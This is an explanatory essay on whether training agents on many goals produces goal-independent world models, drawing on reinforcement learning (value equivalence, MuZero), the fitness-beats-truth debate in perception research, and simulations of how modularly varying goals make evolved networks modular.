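# Whether training on many goals, or for robustness, produces world models that do not depend on goals

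## What would make a world model independent of goals?

A world model is information that predicts how an environment behaves, including how it responds to an agent's actions. Researchers have long debated whether a machine needs one to act intelligently. When a machine learns by pursuing reward, training rewards good results rather than true beliefs, so its world model may end up mixed with the goals it was trained on. One proposed remedy is to train the agent on many goals or under changing conditions, since it might then do best with a single accurate world model that works for all of them.

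The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score instead of from worked answers. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) summarises the standard account, in which an *agent* interacts with an *environment*, a set of states with transitions between them. In each state the agent picks an action, which affects which state comes next. The agent may also receive a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing but doesn't show what it should have done. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

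Some agents are also *goal-conditioned*, meaning that they receive a goal as an input along with their observations, so they can act differently in the same situation when the goal differs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) formalizes this so that fixing the goal gives an ordinary policy.

Engineers traditionally gave a robot separate parts for perceiving, estimating, planning and moving. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a shift toward *end-to-end* design, where one learned model goes straight from sensor readings to actions and the boundaries between those parts blur. They add that a working robot must still perceive and estimate to some degree. But the design no longer guarantees that some part of the robot holds only facts.

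The term "world model" has no settled meaning, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) point out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the *transition function* with bounded error. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. An agent can plan with such a model, but not with a mere record of the present state, which some authors also call a world model.

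Still, an agent needs to know what state the world is in, and often has to infer it. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities the agent should assign to the possible states after seeing the evidence. Suppose that one machine in ten in a factory is faulty, that 80% of faulty machines rattle, and that 5% of sound ones do too. Out of 1,000 machines, 80 faulty ones and 45 sound ones rattle. A rattling machine is therefore faulty with probability 80/125, or 0.64, whatever a repair costs.

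### How wants get into beliefs

In a network trained end to end, the same reward signal adjusts the parts that register facts and the parts that choose actions. Steven Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* illustrates the danger with an imaginary man called Ned, whose whole brain learns by one rule: when something really bad happens, edit the synapses to make it less likely in similar situations. Ned goes camping and wakes to find a huge spider running at him. The rule makes camping less appealing, which is fine. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

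That is wishful thinking in a mechanical sense, which doesn't require the network to hope for anything. Training has pushed something that was supposed to carry information about the world toward reward and away from the evidence.

Ned's case depends on the bad signal coming from his own alarm at the sight of the spider, because seeing fewer spiders then reduces the signal. If the signal came from the bite, a Ned who couldn't recognise spiders would suffer more bites, and the same rule would make him better at recognising them. Reward that comes from outside the agent penalises gross delusion, but not an error that never makes an action worse.

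*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner demonstration. It trains a model of the environment and a policy together on one objective, which favours courses of events that look realistic and earn a high return. The paper proves that when the environment involves chance, the best model under this objective differs from the true one. The best model multiplies the true probability of each course of events by its return, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two outcomes are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 3, the model assigns them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The paper suggests that this optimism may help an agent explore, and the objective includes a penalty that stops it from inflating the estimate of the policy's actual performance.

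The usual protection is to train the world model separately from the policy. Abram Demski, cited by Byrnes, describes one family of learning systems as having an "instrumental" part, which training pushes toward reward, and an "epistemic" part, which it does not. Many agents with an explicit world model already work this way. They fit the model to recorded experience and then train the policy on trajectories that the model generates. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, deliberately biased the predictions of one such agent, DreamerV3, toward high reward. Its average score on a set of Atari games rose from about 97% of the human level to about 153%. Biasing a world model toward reward can therefore improve an agent's score, at least while the agent still has exploring to do.

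Training the model separately doesn't make it completely independent of the goal either. Mete and colleagues recall a 1979 result by Borkar and Varaiya that a model fitted purely to data may become accurate only about the actions that the agent's policy keeps taking. The goal no longer affects the model directly, but it still affects which data the agent collects.

### One repair, nine contracts

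Go back to the rattling machine, and let *p* be the probability that it is faulty. A repair gains *b* if there was a fault and costs *c* if there wasn't. Leaving the machine alone gains and costs nothing. The expected value of repairing is then

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive when *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 7 and *c* = 3, the agent should repair whenever *p* is above 0.3.

The agent repairs the machine whether it bases its choices on 0.4 or 0.9. The correct number is 0.64, but either wrong number earns the same reward as the correct one, so training on reward doesn't correct the error. The agent could even drop the number and store only one bit, for whether to repair the machine when it rattles.

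A single decision also runs belief together with value. Take an agent with *p* = 0.2 for which a useful repair matters four times as much as a needless one, so that *b*/*c* = 4. Its threshold is 1/5, and it is exactly indifferent between repairing and not. An agent with *p* = 0.5 and *b*/*c* = 1 has a threshold of 1/2 and is indifferent too. The first machine is probably sound, the second is a coin toss, and the behaviour is the same. Rearranging the condition for repair shows why:

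*p*/(1 − *p*) × *b*/*c* > 1.

The agent's decision depends only on the product of the odds of a fault and the ratio of the stakes. If the odds are multiplied by four and the ratio is divided by four, the agent does the same thing. A network trained on this one decision might represent only that product, as a sort of general pressure to repair, and there would be no fact of the matter about how much of it was belief and how much was desire.

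Now suppose the agent works under nine contracts with different stakes and receives the contract as its goal. The sum *b* + *c* is always 10 and *c* runs from 1 to 9, so the thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.9. If *p* is 0.64, the agent should repair the machine under the six contracts with thresholds up to 0.6 and leave it alone under the other three. An observer who sees this pattern can infer that *p* is between 0.6 and 0.7. Whatever *p* is, nine correct choices confine it to an interval of width 0.1.

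The agent that believes 0.9 now repairs under the contracts with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, where it shouldn't, and loses 0.6 and 1.6 on average, respectively. Training therefore has an error to correct. The agent's beliefs can also be distinguished from its values, because each contract states the stakes. An inflated *p* affects the agent's choices unless the agent misreads the stakes of every contract by the same factor in the opposite direction.

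However, the goals do not distinguish a belief of 0.61 from one of 0.69. Ninety-nine evenly spaced thresholds would narrow the interval to 0.01, but ninety-nine thresholds packed between 0.1 and 0.2 would leave the agent free to believe anything from 0.2 upward, so the spread of the goals matters as well as their number. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test. The agent also loses little by choosing wrongly when *p* is close to the threshold. The average loss is (*b* + *c*) times the distance between them, so an agent that refuses a repair at a threshold of 0.63 gives up only 0.1. An agent can therefore get the fine distinctions wrong and still have low *regret*, which is the shortfall between its performance and the best possible performance on the same task.

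An agent's choices can reveal what it knows about how the world responds to actions, as well as what it knows about the world's current state. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either fix a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Say the repair takes five steps and the robot has a 70% chance of finding the engineer. If each step works 90% of the time, the repair succeeds 59% of the time and the robot should look for the engineer. If each step works 95% of the time, the repair succeeds 77% of the time and the robot should do it itself. An observer can therefore learn something about the transition function from a competent robot's choice.

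### Recoverable, separate, produced by training

A *goal-independent world model*, in the full sense, is one whose content no single goal distorts and which the agent stores once and uses for every goal. The nine-contract agent could choose correctly under every contract without having one. Suppose rattles vary in loudness, a louder rattle means a fault is more likely, and the agent consists of nine separate habits, one for each contract. Each habit is to repair if the rattle is louder than some cut-off, and training tuned each cut-off separately. If the tuning is good, all nine choices are correct and an observer can work out *p* to within 0.1, even though no part of the agent stores *p*.

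The claim that a world model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour is weaker than the claim that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues prove a version of the weaker claim, and they say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

A further claim is that the agent has a *separate* model, meaning a distinct internal component that carries information about the world and that the agent consults whatever its goal. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains how a well-known result can be mistaken for proof of this claim. In 1970 Conant and Ashby announced that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. On Wentworth's reading, they proved that the best and simplest regulator is *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it. The proof leaves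 open whether any actual regulator goes through those steps.

Whether training produces such an agent is yet another question. Nayebi notes that the classical results show only that optimal control can use posterior beliefs, not that it must. Researchers have since looked for selection theorems, which show that any system that performs well by some standard must have some property. But even these theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and they don't establish whether a given training run will produce one.

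An agent with one shared estimate can adapt more easily than an agent with nine habits when the factory changes. Suppose the share of faulty machines rises from one in ten to three in ten. In the simpler version, where a machine either rattles or doesn't, a rattling machine is now faulty with probability 0.87, which reverses the right choice under the contracts with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. The agent with the shared estimate can learn the new fault rate under any contract and use it under all of them, while the agent with nine habits has to unlearn the old choice separately under each of those two contracts.

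This is a change of conditions rather than of goal. A new contract alters only *b* and *c*, whereas a new fault rate alters the machines, and even an agent with only one goal can need to adapt to that. Under the contract with a threshold of 0.3, the agent should walk past a rattling machine in a plant where one machine in a hundred is faulty, because a rattle there means a fault with probability 0.14. In a plant where one in ten is faulty, it should repair the machine. To do well in both plants, the agent needs to keep track of the fault rate or a proxy for it. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

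### The case for many habits

One reasonable view is that we should not expect this variety to produce a common world model. Richens and colleagues trace this view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. They concede that results have largely supported him, since agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks, but they point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

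Having several goals may even lead an agent to form several models of the world. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) observe that hungry people sort objects by whether they are edible, while cold people sort the same objects by whether they give heat. On this view, an agent with both goals could well end up with two ways of sorting objects and no underlying one that is independent of its goals.

Whether an agent learns separate habits or a shared way of using *p* depends largely on how much storage the habits need. An agent can easily store nine cut-offs for one kind of machine. With twenty kinds it needs 180, whereas a shared scheme needs twenty ways of estimating *p* and one rule that compares *p* with *c*/(*b* + *c*). The shared scheme also handles a new contract immediately, such as one with a threshold of 0.65. But a network with separate cut-offs could probably handle that contract by interpolating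 between its neighbours, and a large network has plenty of room for 180 cut-offs. Unless training penalizes storage, an agent with 180 well-tuned habits gets as much reward on the contracts they cover as an agent with twenty good estimates.

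## What does an agent trained for a single goal need to know?

An agent with one goal can be ignorant of a great deal and still earn the maximum reward. Researchers in two fields have worked out how much such an agent can leave out of its world model, and what changes when it gets a second goal. Reinforcement learning researchers ask how good a model has to be for an agent to plan with it, while perception researchers ask whether we should expect evolution to give animals accurate senses.

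### Models that are good enough to plan with

Many agents plan by estimating *values*. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. To work out values, an agent can start from any guess and improve it step by step. If *v* is the current guess, the improved guess for a state is the expected value of

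*r* + γ*v*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Researchers call this step a *Bellman update*. Repeating it brings the guess ever closer to the policy's true values.

The agent needs a model for this, since the expectation depends on how likely each next state is. But those probabilities affect the update only through the average of *v*, so two models with different probabilities can still give the same update. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions *v*, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. If a model is value equivalent to the true environment, the agent can plan as well with it as with the true environment,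 as long as its planning uses only those policies and functions.

A delivery robot at a junction can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches the north depot with probability 0.8 and the south depot with probability 0.1, and otherwise it gets stuck. If it goes right, the probabilities are 0.2 for north, 0.5 for south and 0.3 for getting stuck. The job ends in all three cases. A client pays 10 for a parcel delivered to either depot, so going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 7 (leaving out γ).

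If the robot's model swaps the two depots, so that going left leads north with probability 0.1 and south with probability 0.8, the model is badly wrong but still gives 9 for left and 7 for right. A cruder model that merges the two depots into a single state called "depot" gives the same values. The robot makes the best choice with any of the three models.

A second client pays 10 for delivery to the south depot and nothing for the north. Going left is now worth 1 and going right is worth 5. The swapped model values left at 8 and right at 2, so the robot goes the wrong way. The merged model can't be used to value either direction. A robot that serves both clients with one model needs that model to distinguish the depots.

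In this small world, two clients are enough to make the model exactly right. The first client fixes at 0.9 the total probability that going left leads to a depot. The second fixes at 0.1 the probability that it leads to the south depot, and the rest follows because probabilities sum to one. A third client who pays 10 at the north depot and 20 at the south adds no constraint, because those payments are the sum of what the first two pay. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, a new function narrows down the acceptable models only if it isn't a weighted sum of functions already in the set.

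The choice of policies matters too. Suppose the model only has to give the right update for a policy that tosses a coin at the junction. Under the first client, that policy is worth 8, the average of 9 for left and 7 for right. A model that swaps the two values also gives 8, so it passes the test, but a robot that planned with it would choose the worse direction. Requiring correct updates for "always go left" and "always go right" rules that model out. In general, if a model gives correct updates for one well-chosen policy per available action, it gives correct updates for every policy.

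Each new policy or function therefore adds equations that an acceptable model must satisfy, so the set of acceptable models shrinks or stays the same. The true model always satisfies them. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a transition function has 360 free numbers. Under Grimm and colleagues' bound, four sufficiently different policies and five independent functions leave at most 200 of them free. With ten independent functions instead of five, only the true model is acceptable.

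However, a single reward may never supply those ten functions. Under the first client, every policy gives the two depots the same value, because the job ends there and the pay is the same, so the robot has no need to tell them apart. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later refinement, requires only that a model give the right value function for each chosen policy, instead of the right update for arbitrary functions. By that standard the swapped model is acceptable for the first client however many policies we add, and we would discover its error only with a client who wants something different.

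Leaving details out of a model can also be an advantage. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, selects the one that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that when an agent can only represent a limited range of models, this method may fail to select a model that would have been perfect for planning, even if one exists within that range. The selected model may instead use its capacity on details that don't affect reward. An agent with one goal and a small memory may therefore do better with a model tailored to that goal, which is one reason not to expect a general model from single-goal training.

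### What MuZero's model learned

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind. Its model has three parts. The first turns the observations so far into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and produces a value and a *policy prior*, which is a first guess about which actions are worth trying. Before each move, MuZero uses the model to search through possible sequences of actions without running the real game.

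Training adjusts MuZero's three parts together so that they predict rewards, values and improved policies. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the objective doesn't require the model to reconstruct what the agent observes. If two screens differ in a way that never affects the score, MuZero can give them the same internal state. This did little harm to its play. In the Atari game *Alien*, MuZero scored about 713,000 points, compared with about 6,400 for the human benchmark.

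Grimm and colleagues say that value equivalence helps to explain successes such as MuZero's. But an agent designed to learn a value-equivalent model may still fail to learn one. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's model met its own objective and how much it helped to improve the policy. They found that the model was poor at evaluating policies that weren't in its training, which limited how much MuZero could gain by planning with it. The policy prior reduced the problem by steering the search toward actions for which the model was more accurate.

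The robot that learned only from coin tosses had a similar fault, since its model was accurate for the policy it had learned from and inaccurate for others. MuZero could still play well despite this fault as long as good play stayed close to the play it had already learned. A new goal would probably cause more trouble, because it tends to require unfamiliar policies, and the old policy prior would steer the search away from them. This claim about new goals is an inference, because the experiments tested new policies and not new rewards.

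A successor, EfficientZero, added a training signal that doesn't use reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a penalty on the squared difference between the internal state the model predicts and the one the agent computes from its next observation. This gives the model another prediction to learn, but it doesn't guarantee a model that would serve other goals, because the target is itself an internal state. A robot that encodes both depots identically can predict that encoding perfectly.

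### Why fitness might beat truth

Natural selection also trains on a single score. An animal's perceptions affect its descendants only through *fitness*, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that selection therefore doesn't, in general, favour true perceptions. In their view, perception evolved to guide action, and fitness differs from truth because the same state of the world can be good for one organism and bad for another, or good for a hungry animal and useless to a full one.

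According to Donald Hoffman's *interface theory of perception*, what we perceive is like the icons on a computer desktop. A folder icon is useful even though nothing in the machine looks like a folder. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs do best at a middling salinity and die if the water is too fresh or too salty. If the frog has only a few distinct percepts, it does best to use them for grades of suitability, so that a pool that is slightly too fresh looks the same as one that is slightly too salty. The robot could merge the two depots for the same reason.

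*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues) turns the argument into a theorem. It models two kinds of organism that receive the same sensory stimuli and compete for the same resources. The "Truth" organism works out which state of the world is most probable given each stimulus, then chooses the stimulus whose most probable state has the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" organism works out the expected fitness of each stimulus by averaging over all the states that could have caused it, then chooses the stimulus with the highest expected fitness.

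Their worked example has three foods, with fitness values of 20, 4 and 3 and prior probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Each food produces one of two stimuli. The first and third foods produce the first stimulus a quarter of the time, and the second food produces it three quarters of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

| Stimulus | Probability of each food | Most probable food | Expected fitness |
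|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/13, 9/13, 3/13 | Second (fitness 4) | 5 |
| Second | 3/15, 3/15, 9/15 | Third (fitness 3) | 6.6 |

The Truth organism compares 4 with 3 and chooses the first stimulus, which brings it 5 on average. The Fitness-only organism chooses the second, which brings it 6.6 on average, because it takes into account the one-in-five chance of finding the rare food. The Truth organism ignores that chance because something else is more likely.

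The theorem covers all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities. If there are *n* possible stimuli, the probability that the Fitness-only organism drives the Truth organism to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). That is 1/3 for four stimuli, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for 101. The Fitness-only organism picks the stimulus with the highest expected fitness by definition, so the Truth organism's choice can't be better. It can only be as good if both choose the same stimulus. Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for this to happen out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives a probability of 2/(*n* − 1).

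This count is hard to accept. The number *n*(*n* − 1)/2 covers only pairs of different stimuli, so it omits the *n* cases in which the two favourites coincide. The count also treats the favourites as unrelated. When each stimulus can come from only one state of the world, that state is also the most probable, and the two organisms always make the same choice. The Truth organism does worse when its senses are coarse and it discards its uncertainty.

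More important, most people wouldn't call the losing strategy an accurate view of the world. Both organisms have the same posterior, but the Truth organism discards everything except the most probable state, while the Fitness-only organism uses all of it. An animal that believed the full posterior and chose by expected fitness would act exactly like the winner. So the theorem is an argument against acting on a single best guess, not against having accurate probabilities.

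The example does show how little of the posterior a single-goal animal has to keep. It can store just the two averages, 5 and 6.6, or only a preference for the second stimulus, just as the repair agent could reduce its estimate to one bit. Suppose the animal then runs short of a nutrient that only the second food provides, and the fitness values become 0, 10 and 0. The first stimulus is now worth about 6.9 and the second 2. The animal can work this out at once if it kept the posterior, but not if it kept only the old averages.

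In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark also simulate the evolution of perception, using evolutionary games and genetic algorithms. They report that perceptions tuned to fitness can drive accurate ones to extinction. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random strategies, lets the successful ones reproduce with occasional mutations, and repeats this over many generations. According to Berke and colleagues, the organisms in these simulations had to choose under only one payoff function at a time.

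### Several goals and one perceptual system

Berke and colleagues kept the general design but gave their frog two goals, laying eggs and eating fly larvae, the best of which live in fresh water. If the frog perceives only how suitable a pool is for eggs, it can't tell pools that are too fresh for eggs, where it should feed, from pools that are too salty. Perceiving only whether the water is very fresh would let it feed but not find a good place for its eggs. A single perceptual system that serves both needs has to come closer to tracking salinity itself.

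The simulations have eleven resources, numbered in order, and an organism sees each one as red or green. A perceptual strategy assigns a colour to each resource. Berke and colleagues count a strategy as *veridical*, or true to the world, if the colours follow the order, with all the red resources on one side and all the green ones on the other. For example, seeing resources 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green is veridical. A strategy that shows both ends as red and the middle as green is ideal for a payoff that peaks in the middle, but it isn't veridical.

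Each simulation began with 1,000 organisms with random strategies, only about 1% of which were veridical. In each generation, every organism made 100 choices among between two and eleven resources. Each choice used a payoff function drawn at random from a fixed set. The set excluded functions that only rose or only fell along the scale, because those would trivially favour veridical perception. The organism always knew the current function, calculated which colour had the higher expected payoff under it, and took a resource of that colour. Organisms then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the eleven colours in an offspring's strategy had a 0.1% chance of flipping.

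Berke and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times for each of nine sizes of the set of payoff functions, with 1,500 generations per run. With one function, a veridical strategy was the most common at the end of 8% of the runs, usually because the payoff happened to be higher toward one end of the scale. That share was 12% with five functions, passed half with 200, and reached 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all surviving organisms split the eleven resources on the scale into five and six, the most even division possible.

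Two goals can be enough to make an animal's perception accurate if they are different enough, as they were for the robot with two clients. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the overlap was above 99%, 90% of the runs produced a non-veridical strategy. At about 50% overlap, 91% produced a veridical one, and at about 10% all of them did. Hundreds of goals may have seemed necessary in the first set because its payoff functions were chosen at random and many of them were similar.

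"Veridical" here means only that the winning organisms have one bit of information about an eleven-step scale, and that this bit is consistent with the scale's order. They can't tell resource 1 from resource 5. The result also depends on neighbouring resources having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues expect no strategy to have an advantage if payoffs vary erratically from one resource to the next, and they argue that perceiving such a scale would then be useless.

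Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies the mathematics that the simulations lacked. He treats a task as a number attached to each state of the world, which the organism has to estimate from its percept. The error added by giving two states the same percept depends on the average squared difference between their numbers across all the tasks. For the two depots, the difference is 0 under the first client and 10 under the second. If the clients appear equally often, the average squared difference is 50. If the second client appears once in a hundred jobs, the average is 1, so merging the depots still adds a small error. Merging two states adds no error only when every task gives them the same number.

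An encoding therefore loses nothing exactly when it keeps apart every pair of states that some task distinguishes. Dalla Riva calls this *ecological veridicality*, since it is accuracy about what the organism's tasks depend on and no more. New tasks can add to the distinctions an encoding must preserve, but they can't remove any. He derives the fitness-beats-truth result as the special case of a single task. An organism with fewer percepts than distinctions to preserve has to merge some states, and the best encoding merges those whose confusion reduces performance least.

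His own simulations are less encouraging about what selection will produce. He gave organisms enough percepts to tell all eleven states apart and tried six families of tasks. Under the family that separated the states most clearly, about 65% of the population evolved fully accurate perception. Under the next, about 15% did, and under the other four almost none. Yet the least accurate populations also had the lowest average losses. The states they confused differed so little in their consequences that confusing them did little harm, so selection barely favored telling them apart.

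Hoffman and others who share his view anticipated the question about multiple goals. In a passage quoted by both Berke and colleagues and Dalla Riva, Hoffman and Singh saw "no principled reason why" serving more fitness functions should make perception more accurate, but they left the question open until someone built detailed models. Prakash and colleagues also consider fitness functions that change over time, in a preprint that predates the simulations by Berke's group. They argue that both organisms face the same function at any given moment, so the Fitness-only organism keeps its advantage.

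That reply is correct about their two organisms, but it depends on the Fitness-only organism having accurate information about the world. To keep its advantage, the organism has to recalculate its expected fitness whenever the fitness function changes. For that it needs its prior probabilities and the way in which states of the world produce stimuli, and Prakash and colleagues assume that it knows both. It can then apply each new goal to the information it has kept. The reply doesn't apply to an organism whose percepts record only how good things were for the last goal.

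### Perception that stays fixed while goals change

A defender of the interface theory could also argue that an apple looks one way when we want to eat it and another when we want to throw it, and that neither appearance is true to the apple. Berke and colleagues answer that human perception doesn't seem to work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Some experiments seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters gave people another explanation for wearing the backpack. On this view, perception is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that goals can change what we do with a percept and where we direct our attention, but not the percept itself.

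Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this view is controversial, and they make their argument conditional on it. In their simulations it holds by design. Every organism has to use the same colours for every payoff function, and the program provides the rule that combines the colours with the current goal, so only the colours evolve. The simulations therefore show how a shared perceptual system evolves when it serves many goals, but they can't show that evolution would produce a shared system. Dalla Riva's theorem starts from the same assumption.

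Even a fixed perceptual system can avoid the pressure to represent the world accurately if it is large enough. Berke and colleagues note that an organism able to perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote a separate dimension to each task. Its perception would stay the same when its goals changed, but each of those dimensions would still be an interface for a single task. Their result requires far more tasks than perceptual dimensions. That may be true of animals, but it is less obviously true of a large neural network trained on a modest list of goals.

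An artificial agent's perception can also change with its goal, because a goal-conditioned network can process the same observation differently for each goal from the first layer onward. If the delivery robot has to recognise whether it is at the north depot, at the south depot or stuck, a fixed encoding needs three percepts to serve both clients. If the encoding can depend on the client, two percepts are enough for the robot to estimate every payment correctly. For the first client it distinguishes "at a depot" from "stuck", and for the second it distinguishes "at the south depot" from "anywhere else". An observer who collected its percepts under both clients could work out which of the three outcomes had occurred, although the robot itself never distinguishes all three at once.

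## Do goals that vary in a modular way produce modular networks?

Berke's simulated frogs had one perceptual system because the program specified one. To learn whether selection would produce a shared part on its own, we need experiments in which evolution can wire a network in any way. Biologists have run such experiments to find out why living things are *modular*, meaning that they divide into parts with many links inside them and few between them. Animals have a separate heart and liver, for example, whereas simulated evolution usually produces networks in which almost everything affects everything else.

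In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that the difference comes from the goals. Simulations usually select for one fixed goal, while organisms face changing goals that share components. An animal may hunt different prey in different seasons, for example, but it has to see and run in all of them. Kashtan and Alon used the term *modularly varying goals* for a sequence of goals that combine the same sub-goals in different ways.

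### The circuits and the retina

Their first experiment evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, simple components that output "false" only when both inputs are "true". Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, give an example with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and the goal

(*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*).

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the circuit should output "true" when *x* differs from *y* and *w* differs from *z*. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution typically found a compact circuit with no recognisable modules. In this case, the circuit had 10 gates.

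In the other condition, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and the same formula with OR in place of AND. Evolution now typically found a circuit with three modules. In the 11-gate example, one module computes *x* XOR *y*, another computes *w* XOR *z*, and the last combines their results. When the goal changes, mutations rewire the last module and leave the other two unchanged.

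The second experiment used small neural networks with eight inputs, arranged like a retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half as a right object. One goal was to report whether both objects were present, and the other whether at least one was. The networks evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers when the goals alternated, but not when the goal was fixed.

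When the goals shared no sub-goals, switching between them usually produced what Kashtan and colleagues call evolutionary confusion. The networks did not become modular and rarely reached a solution sooner.

Evolution was also much faster with modular goals than with a fixed goal, even though the modular goals kept changing. Kashtan and Alon measured how many generations it took to reach a perfect solution from a random start. In the logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time it took to reach the fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times greater, so it takes only about twice as long when goals alternate.

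### Measuring modularity

These studies mostly use a score called *Q*, which compares a network's links with what we would expect by chance. An algorithm divides the network into modules in whatever way makes the score highest. Let *L* be the number of links in the network, *l* the number inside a given module, and *d* the number of link-ends attached to that module's nodes. Then *Q* is the sum, over all the modules, of

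*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)².

Two triangles joined by a single link form a network with seven links. Each triangle contains three of the links and has half the link-ends, so dividing the network into the two triangles gives a score of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If we instead link each of the six nodes to every other, no division scores above 0.

Even a random network usually has some division that scores above 0, so researchers often rescale *Q* against random networks. On this scale, Kashtan and colleagues put non-modular structures at around 0, typical modular ones above 0.2, and the most modular at 1. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) shows one evolved network whose score falls from 0.18 to −0.1 after rescaling, and another whose score rises from 0.39 to 0.7.

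Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) report raw *Q* values for the retina task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Networks selected for performance on a fixed goal had a median *Q* of 0.18. Alternating goals at the most favourable switching rates produced about as much modularity as a different method, which reached 0.42.

*Q* is calculated from a network's links, not from the signals they carry. Two strong links between parts of a network lower *Q* even if they always cancel each other out, which leaves the parts independent in practice. A high score also doesn't show what each module computes, so the better studies also check whether the modules match the sub-goals.

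### Why switching could favour modules

Suppose a population of circuits has solved the AND goal. Many different circuits solve it, and most of them are not modular. When the goal changes to OR, the correct answer changes whenever exactly one of the XORs is true. This happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so every circuit that was perfect now gets half its answers wrong.

After the goal changes, a circuit's success depends on how far it is from a solution to the new goal. In a tangled circuit, a mutation that corrects some answers tends to spoil others, so the circuit may need many coordinated changes. A circuit with separate XOR modules needs changes only in its final part, so its descendants reach high fitness first and take over the population. Twenty generations later the goal switches back, and selection again favors the circuits that need few changes. After many switches, the population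 is in a region where solutions to the two goals are a few mutations apart.

Selection here favors circuits that are close to a solution for the other goal, and it favors modularity only as a way of getting close. A non-modular circuit that was one mutation away from solving the other goal would do just as well.

The solvable model from 2009 gives an exact version of this picture for a much simpler system, using a matrix instead of a circuit. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. With two inputs, the first output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. The second output works the same way, so it is enough to follow the first. In a modular matrix, each output depends only on its own input, so *b* is 0. Fitness falls with the squared error of the outputs plus ε times the squared size of the entries, where ε is a small number.

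The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), which requires

*a* + *b* = 1.

The modular solution *a* = 1, *b* = 0 satisfies this, but so does *a* = *b* = 1/2, which has a lower cost because 1/4 + 1/4 is less than 1. Evolution under this goal alone therefore ends at the non-modular solution. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires

*a* − *b* = 1.

The solution to the second equation with the smallest *a*² + *b*² is also non-modular, with *a* = 1/2 and *b* = −1/2. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfy both equations.

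Evolution can be modelled by letting *a* and *b* move uphill in fitness at a speed proportional to the slope. Under the first goal, errors in the sum *a* + *b* shrink at a rate of 4 + 2ε. The difference *a* − *b* doesn't affect the output, so only the cost acts on it, and it drifts toward 0 at a rate of 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the sum settles about 200 times faster than the difference. Under the second goal, the sum and the difference switch roles.

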